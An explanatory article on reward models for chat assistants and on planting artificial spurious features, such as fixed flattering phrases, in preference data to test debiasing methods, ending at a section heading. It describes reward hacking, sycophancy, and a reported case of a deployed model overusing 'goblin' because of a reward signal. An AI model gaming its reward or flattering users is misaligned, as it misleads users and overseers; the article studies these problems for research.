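# Planting Artificial Spurious Features to Test Reward Model Debiasing

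## Reward models, spurious features and the idea of planting one

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because they cannot write down what makes an answer good, but they can ask people or another AI system which of two answers is better and fit a model to the choices. A well-known weakness of this method is that the preferred answers often share features unrelated to quality, and the reward model learns to reward those too. Researchers have proposed many remedies, called debiasing methods. One common way to test a remedy is to add such a feature to the training data on purpose, such as a fixed opening phrase on most of the preferred answers, and check whether the trained model still rewards it.

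### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. In an invented example, the prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A says that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature, which firms the crumb. Answer B says that cold air draws the water out of the loaf. An annotator who knows some food chemistry picks A.

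Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, r. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each p as e^r turns this into

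P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, so a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own.

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions disagree with the labels. For one pair the loss is

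−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. Suppose that partway through training the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Had the annotator picked B, the same two scores would have produced a loss of 1.17. Each training step nudges the network's weights so that gaps which agree with the labels widen and gaps which disagree with them shrink. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data, because more passes lead to overfitting.

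### How a spurious feature earns reward

That formula has no term for quality, so the model can lower the loss by using any property of the text that helps predict which answer was chosen. Some of these properties are ones the developers wanted the model to learn, such as whether the explanation is true. Others are spurious features, which help predict the choice without making the answer better.

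Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, distinguish causal from spurious attributes by stability. Causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine the true reward, and this link should hold if someone collected the data again with other annotators or another answer-writing model. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, merely correlate with the preferences in one dataset, so those correlations might change or vanish in the new data.

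*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how much a model can gain from a spurious feature. If 80% of the winning answers are longer than the losing ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and ignoring the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a model that looked only at length and gave the longer answer a fixed bonus would do best with a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Its average loss would be 0.50, against 0.69 for a model that scored both answers equally. A real reward model also extracts some signal about quality, and if that signal were perfect, the length bonus might well be redundant. But the signal is never perfect, and length is much easier to compute than whether a claim is true.

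In the worst case, a spurious feature and real quality are perfectly correlated in the training pairs. Liu and colleagues show that a model in which the feature contributes to the preference then fits exactly as well as one in which it doesn't, and collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates error caused by too little data, which shrinks as the dataset grows, from error caused by correlations in the data, which does not. It describes two ways such correlations arise. Longer answers may be overrepresented among the good ones, so that the model learns to reward length even though the labels are correct. Or the annotators may like flattery, which biases the labels themselves.

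A reward model has a natural bias when it relies on a spurious feature that nobody planted. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, describe the familiar natural biases with examples. Reward models often score a longer answer higher even when the extra words carry no information. They can favour answers that flatter the user or agree with whatever the user just said, which the literature calls sycophancy. They can also favour lists and similar formatting over plain prose, even when prose would suit the question better.

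### What happens when developers optimise the score

Developers use a reward model's scores to select answers and to train language models. Both uses amplify whatever the reward model overrates, so even a small length bonus can do harm, though it would do little if the model only graded existing answers.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 5% of a language model's answers open with a phrase that the reward model overrates. With a single sample, users see the phrase 5% of the time. With 64 samples, about 96% of prompts have at least one candidate that opens with it, and if the bonus for the phrase is big enough, such a candidate gets the highest score. The phrase can then appear in nearly every answer users see, even though the language model hasn't changed.

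Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself. It usually trains the model to maximize the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for drifting from the model that training started from. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not distinguish between a score that rose because the explanations got better and one that rose because they got longer. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the answers do not get better.

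OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a deployed product, ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, that signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the signal only when training the Nerdy personality, but the words also spread to answers outside it. The account does not describe how OpenAI built the signal, so it may not have been a Bradley-Terry model, but the mechanism is the one described above.

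Optimisation does not amplify every reward model bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, point out that a language model may hardly ever produce the odd text that a reward model overrates. They also think it is hard to predict which biases will surface, or when.

### Nobody has the full list

A developer can easily check a remedy for length bias by counting words, but biases that nobody has thought of are a harder problem.

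Reward models probably have many spurious features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for them. One language model proposes candidate features, others rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and the search keeps the features that raise the reward model's score but make the answer worse according to a stronger judge model. They ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights, and found 17 candidates, including triple spaces between words and the closing phrase "Hope this helps!". Of the 17, 10 held up on new prompts. The search found the triple spaces by luck, because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. It started with spelling errors, which the reward model scored down, then moved to doubled words and from there to extra spacing. The search found candidates in only 7 of its 20 topics, and the researchers say they have likely not found all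 such features.

The training data don't come with a list of spurious features either. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out that practitioners don't clearly understand what preference data encode, and find that the preferences vary between datasets. For example, Reddit users like jokes and informality, while the annotators behind two other datasets dislike them. So whether a joke counts as a spurious feature seems to depend on who the assistant is for.

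That points to a second gap, because even for a well-known feature, nobody knows quite how much it should count. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with correct answers in concise and verbose versions. An older model preferred verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, showed the opposite one and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. The right weight for formatting is even less clear. In a sample of the training data for several popular reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In their tests, reward models' preferences differed less from people's on structure than on the other features they studied. Some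 of the preference for lists is presumably correct, and a method that removed it entirely would make the reward model worse.

All this makes it very hard to check whether a method removes biases nobody has named. Srivastava and colleagues make roughly this claim for their method, Crome. It trains the reward model on edited answers, using no information about which features are spurious, and they argue that this reduces sensitivity to a much larger set of them. Part of their evidence is an improvement of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. But Crome also trains the model to respond more sharply to quality, which could account for the improvement by itself. Measuring length bias before and after training would be more direct, but length bias is already well known, so the result wouldn't show whether Crome removes unnamed biases.

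### Planting a feature

Planting avoids this problem by creating a bias that the experimenters know about, without requiring them to build that knowledge into the debiasing method. They take a preference dataset, pick a feature that doesn't make an answer better, and add it to the answers, mostly the chosen ones. For the bread question, it might look like this.

| | Chosen answer (A) | Rejected answer (B) |
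|---|---|---|
| Before planting | Starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature, which firms the crumb. | Cold air sucks the water out of the loaf. |
| After planting | Here is my reply. Starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature, which firms the crumb. | Cold air sucks the water out of the loaf. |

The edit changes neither the label nor the quality of answer A, but it gives the reward model a second way to lower the loss on this pair. If the model starts from the earlier gap of 0.8 and learns to add one point for "Here is my reply", the gap grows to 1.8 and the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.15, even though the model has learned nothing about bread. A single pair would probably not be enough to teach the model this, so the experimenters repeat the edit across many pairs.

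Moving the phrase from A to B shows whether the reward model rewards it. A model that ignores the phrase still scores A 0.8 higher than B. A model that adds a point for the phrase now scores B at 1.4 and A at 1.2, so it picks the wrong explanation.

The experimenters therefore know the planted feature's exact words, which they can add or delete at will, and its strength, because they decided how often the words appear on each side. They also know that the phrase should earn no reward, whereas the reward that length or lists should earn is disputed. They can withhold the phrase from the debiasing method, so that it stands in for a bias nobody has discovered, while still knowing what to check for.

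The practice is by now fairly common. Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used "Yes, you are right.", mostly on chosen answers, and call the result an "artificial but controlled" correlation. Flattering prefixes turn up again in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) and in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026). Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy applied the same idea to detection, adding a known bonus directly to a reward model's scores to see whether the first stage of their search would propose the right feature. (The "no reward" answer is cleanest for a phrase without content. "Yes, you are right" can be true, and then it is arguably part of a good answer.)

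The uniformity that makes planted features convenient may also make them unrepresentative of natural biases. A planted phrase is usually the same string in the same place, whatever the prompt. Length varies by degree and often accompanies real detail, and flattery can take many forms. Natural biases also differ in how easily they can be removed. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation, but sycophancy was resistant to the same method. A fixed opening phrase seems likely to be one of the easier cases, but this needs to be measured. Two questions are therefore whether a debiasing method that succeeds on a planted feature also succeeds on natural biases, and whether planted features are easier to detect and remove than the ones reward models acquire on their own.

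## How a planted-feature test is built and measured

Researchers who plant a feature must decide what to plant, how to tie it to the preference labels and how much information about it to give the debiasing method. Two studies can plant the same phrase at apparently the same 80/20 rate, yet the reward model in one can learn a bonus for the phrase twice as large as in the other. Studies also use different measures, and a method can pass on one measure and fail on another.

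### Choosing the feature

Most published tests plant a fixed opening phrase, but the simplest option is a single word. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built school mathematics data in which correct solutions contained "the", "number" or "in" and incorrect ones never did. For questions about a document, they used a stray date, such as 1947. They trained language models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but the ways of planting are the same. Such a word clearly deserves no reward, but keeping one as common as "in" out of every incorrect solution presumably constrains the wording in other ways, so the planted feature may be less isolated than it looks.

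A stylistic habit is closer to the biases that reward models acquire on their own. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which introduces the debiasing method DIR, uses bold text and lists as well as a flattering phrase. Ordinary preference data already contain bold text and lists, so the experimenters control only part of the model's exposure to them.

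A topic is the least artificial feature to plant. Wang and colleagues used customer reviews, with topics such as food for restaurants and acting for films. The prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, and the two answers are the right label and the wrong one. Both answers share the prompt's topic, so a fixed bonus for food would raise both scores equally. To exploit the correlation, the reward model has to learn a conditional rule, such as favouring "positive" when the review mentions food.

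### Tying the feature to the label

Inserting fixed text takes only a few lines of code, but the text may not fit the response. For example, "Sure, here is the response:" makes little sense before a refusal.

Vagueness and flattery in general can't be added as a fixed string, so researchers have a language model rewrite the answer. It is hard for the rewrite to change only the intended feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected people's preferences on 100 rewritten pairs for each feature as a baseline for how much the rewriting should matter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses an automatic check. GPT-4o minimally rewrites a rejected answer to add the feature, and a judge model compares it with the chosen answer. The pair is kept only if the feature appears in the rewritten answer alone and the chosen answer is still better in substance. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each of three reward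 models. The pairs were meant to teach a biased reward model not to favor the feature, but applying the same procedure to chosen answers would plant a bias.

A rewrite can carry traces of the model that wrote it, besides the planted feature. If GPT-4o rewrites only one answer in each pair, the reward model may learn to recognise GPT-4o's phrasing instead of flattery. Having GPT-4o also rewrite the other answer, without adding flattery, would help.

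Experimenters can also leave the text unchanged and select examples in which an existing feature correlates with the label. Wang and colleagues filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive one concerned food. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, kept positive shoe reviews about colour and negative ones about size. This method uses only sentences that customers wrote, but the selected groups may differ in unintended ways, for example if people write longer reviews when a shoe doesn't fit. Experimenters also can't measure the topic's effect by deleting it, because there is no version of the same review without the topic.

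The last technique is to add pairs with false labels. The formatting experiment with DIR started with 71,600 ordinary training pairs. The experimenters then added pairs in which a bold answer was labelled as better than an otherwise identical plain one (0.7% of the training pairs, or roughly 500), and about twice as many for lists. Only formatting could explain these labels, which makes each pair unusually informative but also makes its label wrong. A filter for mislabelled pairs might therefore catch them, whereas inserting a phrase leaves every label as correct as it was before.

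### Coverage and direction rate

Two numbers describe how an inserted phrase is related to the preference labels. Coverage is the share of preference pairs in which exactly one answer has the phrase. Pairs in which both or neither have it don't count, because a bonus for the phrase wouldn't change the difference between the two answers' rewards. The direction rate is the share of covered pairs in which the chosen answer has the phrase. Suppose experimenters add the phrase to only the chosen answer in 280 of 1,000 pairs and to only the rejected answer in another 120. Coverage is then 40% (400 of 1,000), and the direction rate is 70% (280 of 400).

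The direction rate alone determines how much reward the phrase should end up with under the Bradley-Terry loss. To see why, take two answers A and B, and let g be the score gap that correctly describes how likely A is to win before anyone plants anything. The odds that A is the chosen answer are then e^g. Now suppose A carries the phrase and B doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

e^g × P(phrase on A only, if A is chosen) / P(phrase on A only, if B is chosen).

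Write c for coverage and d for the direction rate. If the experimenters looked only at the label when they inserted the phrase, the top of the fraction is c × d and the bottom is c × (1 − d). Coverage cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log-odds that A is chosen = g + ln(d / (1 − d)).

When both answers or neither contain the phrase, that arrangement is equally likely whichever answer was chosen, so the log-odds stay at g. A reward model can match all of these cases exactly by keeping its original scores and adding ln(d / (1 − d)) to every answer with the phrase. These scores minimize the expected Bradley-Terry loss. The derivation requires that insertion depend only on the label, a condition that natural features such as length rarely meet.

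Coverage affects how hard training pushes the model towards that optimum. Consider pairs whose answers are otherwise equally good. A phrase with an 80% direction rate lets the model reduce its loss on each covered pair from 0.69 to 0.50, just as length did when 80% of the winning answers were longer. At 10% coverage, the average reduction over the whole dataset is 0.019 per pair. A phrase with a 70% direction rate reduces the loss less on each covered pair, but at 80% coverage the average reduction is 0.066, more than three times as much. The second phrase therefore has a smaller bonus at the optimum, but training is probably more likely to reach that bonus in a single pass through the data.

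A planted feature with a nonzero optimum can still have little effect on the trained model. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose tools, and planted a cue in their prompts. The agents relied on the cue when at least 80% of the examples containing it were paired with the search tool, but hardly at all at 70%. This training differs from Bradley-Terry training, so the threshold may not apply to reward models.

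### Published settings on one scale

The flattery experiment in the DIR study uses the definitions above, with coverage of 20%, 40% and 80% and direction rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. At a direction rate of 70%, the optimal reward for the phrase is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

The setting used by Wang and colleagues can be read in two ways. They add the phrase to the chosen answer with 80% probability and, "conversely", to the rejected answer with 20% probability. If exactly one answer in each pair gets the phrase, coverage is 100%, the direction rate is 80% and the optimal reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But they could also be making a separate draw for each answer.

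*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* gives the probability of adding the phrase as 0.8 for chosen answers and 0.2 for rejected ones. With independent draws, the phrase appears in only the chosen answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and in only the rejected answer in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Both answers contain it in 16% of pairs, and neither does in another 16%. Coverage is therefore 64% + 4% = 68%, the direction rate is 0.64/0.68 = 94%, and the optimal reward is ln(0.64/0.04) = ln 16 = 2.77, exactly twice the reward for the exclusive version.

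Liu and colleagues added their phrase to a tenth of the chosen answers and to no rejected ones. The direction rate is therefore 100%, and the bonus has no finite optimum because increasing it always lowers the loss a little further. In practice, the bonus stops growing when training stops. If 0.1% of all answers had already opened with the phrase before the experiment, the optimum would be finite, at about 4.7. Liu and colleagues' reward model reads both answers together and outputs which one is better, so it has no separate score for each answer, but the same log-odds apply to its output.

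| Study | Insertion rule | Coverage | Direction rate | Optimal reward for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* | one answer in each covered pair | 20%, 40% or 80% | 30%, 50% or 70% | −0.85, 0 or 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues, exclusive reading | one answer in every pair | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Wang and colleagues, independent reading | separate draws | 68% | 94% | 2.77 |
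| *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* | separate draws | 68% | 94% | 2.77 |
| Liu and colleagues | chosen answers only | 10% | 100% | no finite value |
| Shuieh and colleagues, planted words | chosen answers only | 10% or 90% | 100% | no finite value |

Shuieh and colleagues describe their two settings as 10% and 90% "spuriousness". This scale varies only coverage, so comparing the two settings tests how readily a model learns a perfect cue.

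The test from Ng and colleagues doesn't fit in the table because its rule depends on the prompt as well as the label. Each prompt contains the user's guess at the answer. When the guess is right, the chosen answer opens with "Yes, you are right." with probability 0.8. When the guess is wrong, the rejected answer opens with that phrase with probability 0.2. If half the guesses are right, coverage is 50% and the direction rate is 80%, and a model that ignored the guess would do best by giving the phrase a bonus of 1.39. A model that could check the guess would do better by rewarding the phrase after right guesses and penalising it after wrong ones, which is arguably what a good reward model should do.

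These differences can change the advice a user gets. Suppose someone asks whether rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. The better answer warns that bacteria can leave a toxin that survives reheating, while the weaker one says that reheating makes the rice safe. Without the planted phrase, the better answer leads by 2 points, which gives it an 88% chance of winning. When the phrase is added to the weaker answer, the better answer still leads by 1.15 points after a 70/30 plant and by 0.61 after an exclusive 80/20 plant, where its chance of winning is 65%. After independent insertion at 0.8 and 0.2, the weaker answer leads by 0.77, so anyone who used this reward model to choose an answer would tell the user that reheating makes the rice safe.

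### What the experimenters give the method

In an informed test, the experimenters give the debiasing method information about the planted feature. DIR receives a label recording the feature for each training pair, and trains the reward model so that the model's internal representation carries as little information about that label as possible. Wang and colleagues' method groups answers by whether they contain the phrase and penalises differences between the groups' scores. In a blind test, the method receives only the preference pairs.

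A method can also learn which feature to target from examples. *SteerRM* (2026) picks out the components of a reward model's internal activations that respond to formatting, then adjusts them. It finds these components using 500 synthetic pairs that contrast formatted and plain text. About 100 pairs worked nearly as well, but the selection became less stable with 50. Pairs from an existing benchmark led to 7 of the same top 10 components. Someone has to suspect formatting before choosing the pairs, even though nobody has to define it, so a test of such a method is still informed.

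Some studies compare informed and blind methods on the same planted feature. DIR, which receives information about the planted phrase, is compared with InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's representation in general and does not receive that information. If DIR performs better, the extra information may be the reason. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* instead compares its own blind method, CausalRM, with two methods that receive the planted feature. A better result for CausalRM would be more impressive, provided the researchers tuned the informed methods with equal care.

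A paper's theory and experiments can also differ in whether the method is given the spurious feature. Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how annotators differ, their approach can separate spurious features from real ones without being given either. In their experiments, however, they supply a stand-in for the spurious feature.

Information can also leak into a blind test. Debiasing methods usually have a penalty weight that the researcher has to set. Suppose the researcher tries ten weights and keeps the one that does best when the planted phrase is on the rejected answers. The method wasn't given the phrase, but its penalty is now the right size for that phrase at that strength. A researcher couldn't tune the weight this way for an unknown bias. The researcher could avoid this by choosing the weight on data without a planted feature, or by tuning on one planted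 feature and testing on another. CausalRM has five such settings, and its sensitivity analysis uses mathematics benchmarks without the planted phrase.

The choice of feature can also favour a method. Liu and colleagues' remedy adds training pairs that reuse answers from other prompts, and it assumes that spurious features don't depend on the prompt. A fixed opening phrase fits that assumption perfectly. The test is still blind, but a feature whose meaning changed with the prompt would make it harder.

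### Measuring what the reward model learned

The most direct test of harm is to add the phrase to rejected answers and count how often the reward model still prefers the chosen ones. The DIR study does this with two versions of its evaluation set, one natural and one with the phrase on every rejected answer. A drop in accuracy from the first to the second suggests that the model rewards the phrase. The size of the drop also depends on how far the better answers lead in the test pairs. For example, a bonus of 1.39 overturns a lead of 0.5 points but not a lead of 2. Because the test adds the phrase only to rejected answers, a debiased model that has learned to penalise the phrase will score higher than on the natural set, and this over-correction can be mistaken for robustness.

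Testers can also add only the phrase to an answer and record how much the score changes. This detects a bonus even when it is too small to change the ranking in any test pair. Comparing the change with ln(d / (1 − d)) shows how much of the optimum the model reached. However, debiasing methods can change the scale of all scores. If a method halves every score, the bonus for the phrase also halves, but the rankings do not change.

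It helps to make a second edit that should change the score, because a reward model that barely reacts to a wrong answer could easily look unbiased about a planted phrase. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* does this for mathematics by swapping a correct final answer for a wrong one and leaving the rest of the solution unchanged. InfoRM's score fell in only 29.1% of cases.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead count how often the model scores the version with the feature higher, which they call the skew rate. This avoids the problem of scale but doesn't measure the size of the bonus, since a consistent bonus of 0.01 and one of 3 both give a skew rate of 100%. For natural features, they compare the skew rate with people's preferences, because the ideal rate isn't necessarily 50%.

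Best-of-N tests are closer to how developers use reward models. Liu and colleagues sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from a language model, added the phrase to each with a fixed probability between 5% and 50%, and counted how many of the top-scoring answers contained it. If the reward model were unaffected by the phrase, that share would match the insertion rate. The highest possible share depends on N. At 5% insertion, only 34% of prompts have at least one answer with the phrase among 8, compared with 96% among 64. A share of 30% would therefore mean near-total reliance on the phrase with 8 answers, but a much milder preference with 64.

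After reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each test prompt and reported the share of prompts for which all 50 contained "Yes, you are right." If a model used the phrase in 95% of its answers, independently each time, only about 8% of prompts would meet this criterion, so the reported share can be low even when nearly every answer contains the phrase. The language model had also already trained on the chosen answers, most of which contained the phrase, and tended to produce it by default. Some of the phrase's use after reinforcement learning may therefore remain from that earlier training because the reward model failed to discourage it, rather than because the reward model favored it.

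Finally, researchers can compare the planted model with a control, which is the same model trained on the same data without the plant. Ng and colleagues vary how often the planted phrase goes with the right answer in the test set, and report the model's distance from the control and its worst accuracy across those test sets. Worst-case accuracy is useful alongside any measure of bias because a model can have low bias and still be inaccurate. In their topic experiment, a reward model that gave random scores had the lowest bias of all.

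Comparing a planted model with a clean control isolates the effect of the planted feature only if nothing else differs. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was 70.6% in the clean control and 59.2% with the planted phrase, a fall of 11.4 points. The planted test set adds the phrase to each answer independently with probability 0.3, so it appears on the rejected answer alone in 21% of pairs and on the chosen answer alone in another 21%. A model that always preferred the answer with the phrase would get the first group wrong and the second right. If it kept its clean accuracy on the remaining 58%, it would score about 62%, a fall of less than 9 points, so the rest of the fall must have another cause. The cause may be the starting model. The experimenters had first fine-tuned the planted model's starting model on answers that opened with the phrase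 80% of the time, whereas the control began from an ordinary one. This fine-tuning may have made the planted model worse at judging quality.

### Balanced and reversed plants

A 50/50 plant puts the phrase on chosen and rejected answers equally often. *No More Distractions* (2024), which studies shortcuts in a text classification dataset, uses the more general principle that in data without spurious correlations, every label is equally likely given any word. For preference pairs, this means a direction rate of 50% and log-odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The phrase appears as often as in a 70/30 plant but carries no information about the label.

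Comparing against a balanced 50/50 plant separates the effect of the correlation from the effect of the phrase itself. In the DIR study at 40% coverage, an ordinary reward model trained on the 70/30 plant lost 1.8 points of accuracy when the phrase went on the rejected answers, while one trained on a 50/50 plant lost 2.2. The 1.8-point loss therefore doesn't show that the model had learned the correlation. The loss was clearly larger after the 70/30 plant only at 80% coverage, at 6.7 points versus 1.0. Without the balanced plant, one might credit a debiasing method with removing a bias that the reward model had hardly learned.

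A reversed plant adds the phrase mostly to rejected answers. At a direction rate of 30%, the optimal reward for the phrase is −0.85, so an ordinary model learns to penalise it. The correct reward is still zero, so a good debiasing method should raise the score of answers with the phrase. A method that only lowers the scores of answers with suspected spurious features would do well on the usual plant but fail on the reversed one.

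To catch that failure, the test has to put the phrase on chosen answers. When the phrase is on rejected answers, a learned penalty raises the model's score. After a reversed plant at 80% coverage, the ordinary model in the DIR study scored 90.7% with the phrase on rejected answers, against 82.3% on natural pairs, so it appeared most robust when it had wrongly learned to penalize the phrase.

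## Experiments in which the method is told the planted feature

Researchers have tested three debiasing methods (causal reward modelling, DIR and CARD) by planting the same sentence, "Yes, you are right," and giving each method information about it. All three did better than an ordinary reward model. It is less clear whether the resulting models ignore the sentence or have learned to penalise it.

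### Comparing scores with and without the phrase

Wang and colleagues begin with a definition. If only the spurious feature of an answer changed, a debiased reward model would give it the same score. Testing this directly requires two versions of the answer. That is easy for a fixed phrase, but it is very hard to write a 50-word answer that matches a 100-word answer in everything except length. Their method, causal reward modelling, therefore enforces a weaker condition that needs no rewriting: whether an answer has the feature should reveal nothing about its score. To the Bradley-Terry loss they add

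λ × MMD(scores of answers with the phrase, scores of answers without it).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It compares the averages of many functions of the scores, so two groups with the same average score but a different spread still count as different. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes the difference between groups.

The unconditional version of the method compares all answers that have the phrase with all answers that lack it. The conditional version makes this comparison separately for chosen and rejected answers. Suppose a reward model ignores the phrase and gives chosen answers 1 point on average and rejected answers −1. If exactly one answer in each pair has the phrase, and it is the chosen answer 80% of the time, answers with the phrase average 0.6 and answers without it average −0.6. The unconditional version would then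 penalize an unbiased model, which could reduce the penalty by lowering the scores of answers with the phrase or by shrinking the difference between good and bad answers. The conditional penalty would be zero, because the phrase makes no difference among chosen answers or among rejected ones. The DIR study similarly objects that MMD can force together the scores of groups that really differ.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 1,727 planted examples, using Llama-3 8B. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of test prompts met their criterion for overuse of the phrase. The share was 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one, averaged over three runs. The argument above favours the conditional version but doesn't fully explain this ranking, because the unconditional penalty should, if anything, push harder against the phrase.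 Wang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 10 but don't report which they used for either version, so one penalty may have been stronger.

The criterion is also ambiguous, because the paper reports the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase but describes checking whether any of them did. If the phrase was equally likely on every prompt, 19.78% would mean that about 97% of answers contained it under the "all" reading, and about 0.4% under the "any" reading. "All" seems more plausible, because the language model had already learned to use the phrase from the chosen answers. But a model that used the phrase 80% of the time, roughly the rate in those answers, would almost never use it in all 50. Even 19.78% could therefore be an increase over the starting model, whose rate the paper doesn't give.

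The planted sentence, which tells users they are right, was also true every time, because every prompt included a correct guess from the user. A prompt might read, "Which planet is closest to the sun? I think the answer is Mercury but I'm really not sure." Telling this user they are right is unnecessary but accurate. The experiment shows that the model used the phrase less often with the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the model would agree with a user who guessed Venus. Wang and colleagues also don't report whether the answers that followed the phrase were good.

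### Removing the phrase from the internal state

For each pair, DIR subtracts the reward model's internal state after the rejected answer from its state after the chosen one, and trains a small classifier to predict the feature's label from the difference. It also trains the reward model to make this prediction harder while still fitting the preference labels. The classifier and the reward model take turns updating, so the classifier can adapt when the reward model encodes the phrase in a new way.

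The penalty is an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable contains about another. For each pair, DIR takes the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and subtracts the average log-probability it gives to the labels of all the pairs in the batch. If two labels are equally common and the classifier always puts 90% on the correct one, the penalty is 1.10. If it can only put 50% on each, the penalty is zero. The reward model computes its score from the internal state, so if the state contained no information about the phrase, the score couldn't depend on it.

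The experimenters planted the phrase in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it. The first number in each cell below is accuracy on natural pairs, and the second is accuracy when the rejected answers contain the phrase.

| Coverage | Direction rate | Ordinary model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 85.5 → 91.0 | 88.9 → 91.2 | 89.8 → 93.6 |
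| 20% | 50% | 85.7 → 84.9 | 90.3 → 87.9 | 88.2 → 90.9 |
| 20% | 70% | 85.2 → 83.1 | 86.0 → 86.6 | 87.5 → 85.1 |
| 40% | 30% | 86.0 → 88.9 | 88.1 → 90.3 | 87.4 → 93.9 |
| 40% | 50% | 87.0 → 84.8 | 87.7 → 88.3 | 89.8 → 89.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 → 82.6 | 86.3 → 87.2 | 87.4 → 88.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

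The hardest case is the last row, where the phrase is common and usually marks the chosen answer. When the phrase is on the rejected answers, the ordinary model loses 6.7 points, InfoRM loses 2.4, and DIR loses 1.0. DIR is also the most accurate of the three in that condition, at 86.2%. The experimenters had picked the weight of DIR's penalty in their work on length bias, so they hadn't tuned it to the phrase.

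DIR looks worse on the reversed plants, which have a 30% direction rate. A model that ignored the phrase would score the same in both columns, but DIR's accuracy rises by 4.2 points at 80% coverage and by 6.5 points at 40%. The pattern is clearer when the changes are averaged over the three levels of coverage.

| Direction rate | Ordinary model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +5.6 | +2.3 | +4.8 |
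| 50% | −1.3 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| 70% | −3.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

DIR removes most of the learned bonus but hardly any of the learned penalty. It also seems to penalise the phrase slightly after a balanced plant, when there was no correlation to remove. The mutual information penalty doesn't favour either direction, so the cause is unclear. InfoRM's average change is closer to zero in every row, even though it is given no information about the phrase. DIR and InfoRM are about equally accurate on natural pairs, at 87.9% and 87.7% on average. DIR is more accurate only when the phrase is on the rejected answers, and some of that lead may come from penalising the phrase.

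These changes may partly reflect a difference in difficulty, because the two columns may come from different pairs, and one group could be harder than the other. The paper describes two versions of a single evaluation set, but the overall accuracy it gives for each setting is mostly close to an average of the two columns weighted by coverage. At 80% coverage, the natural column counts for about a fifth. A difference in difficulty would shift all three models in the same row of the table, though, so it wouldn't easily explain why DIR's accuracy rises after a balanced plant while the ordinary model's falls.

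### Splitting the representation in two

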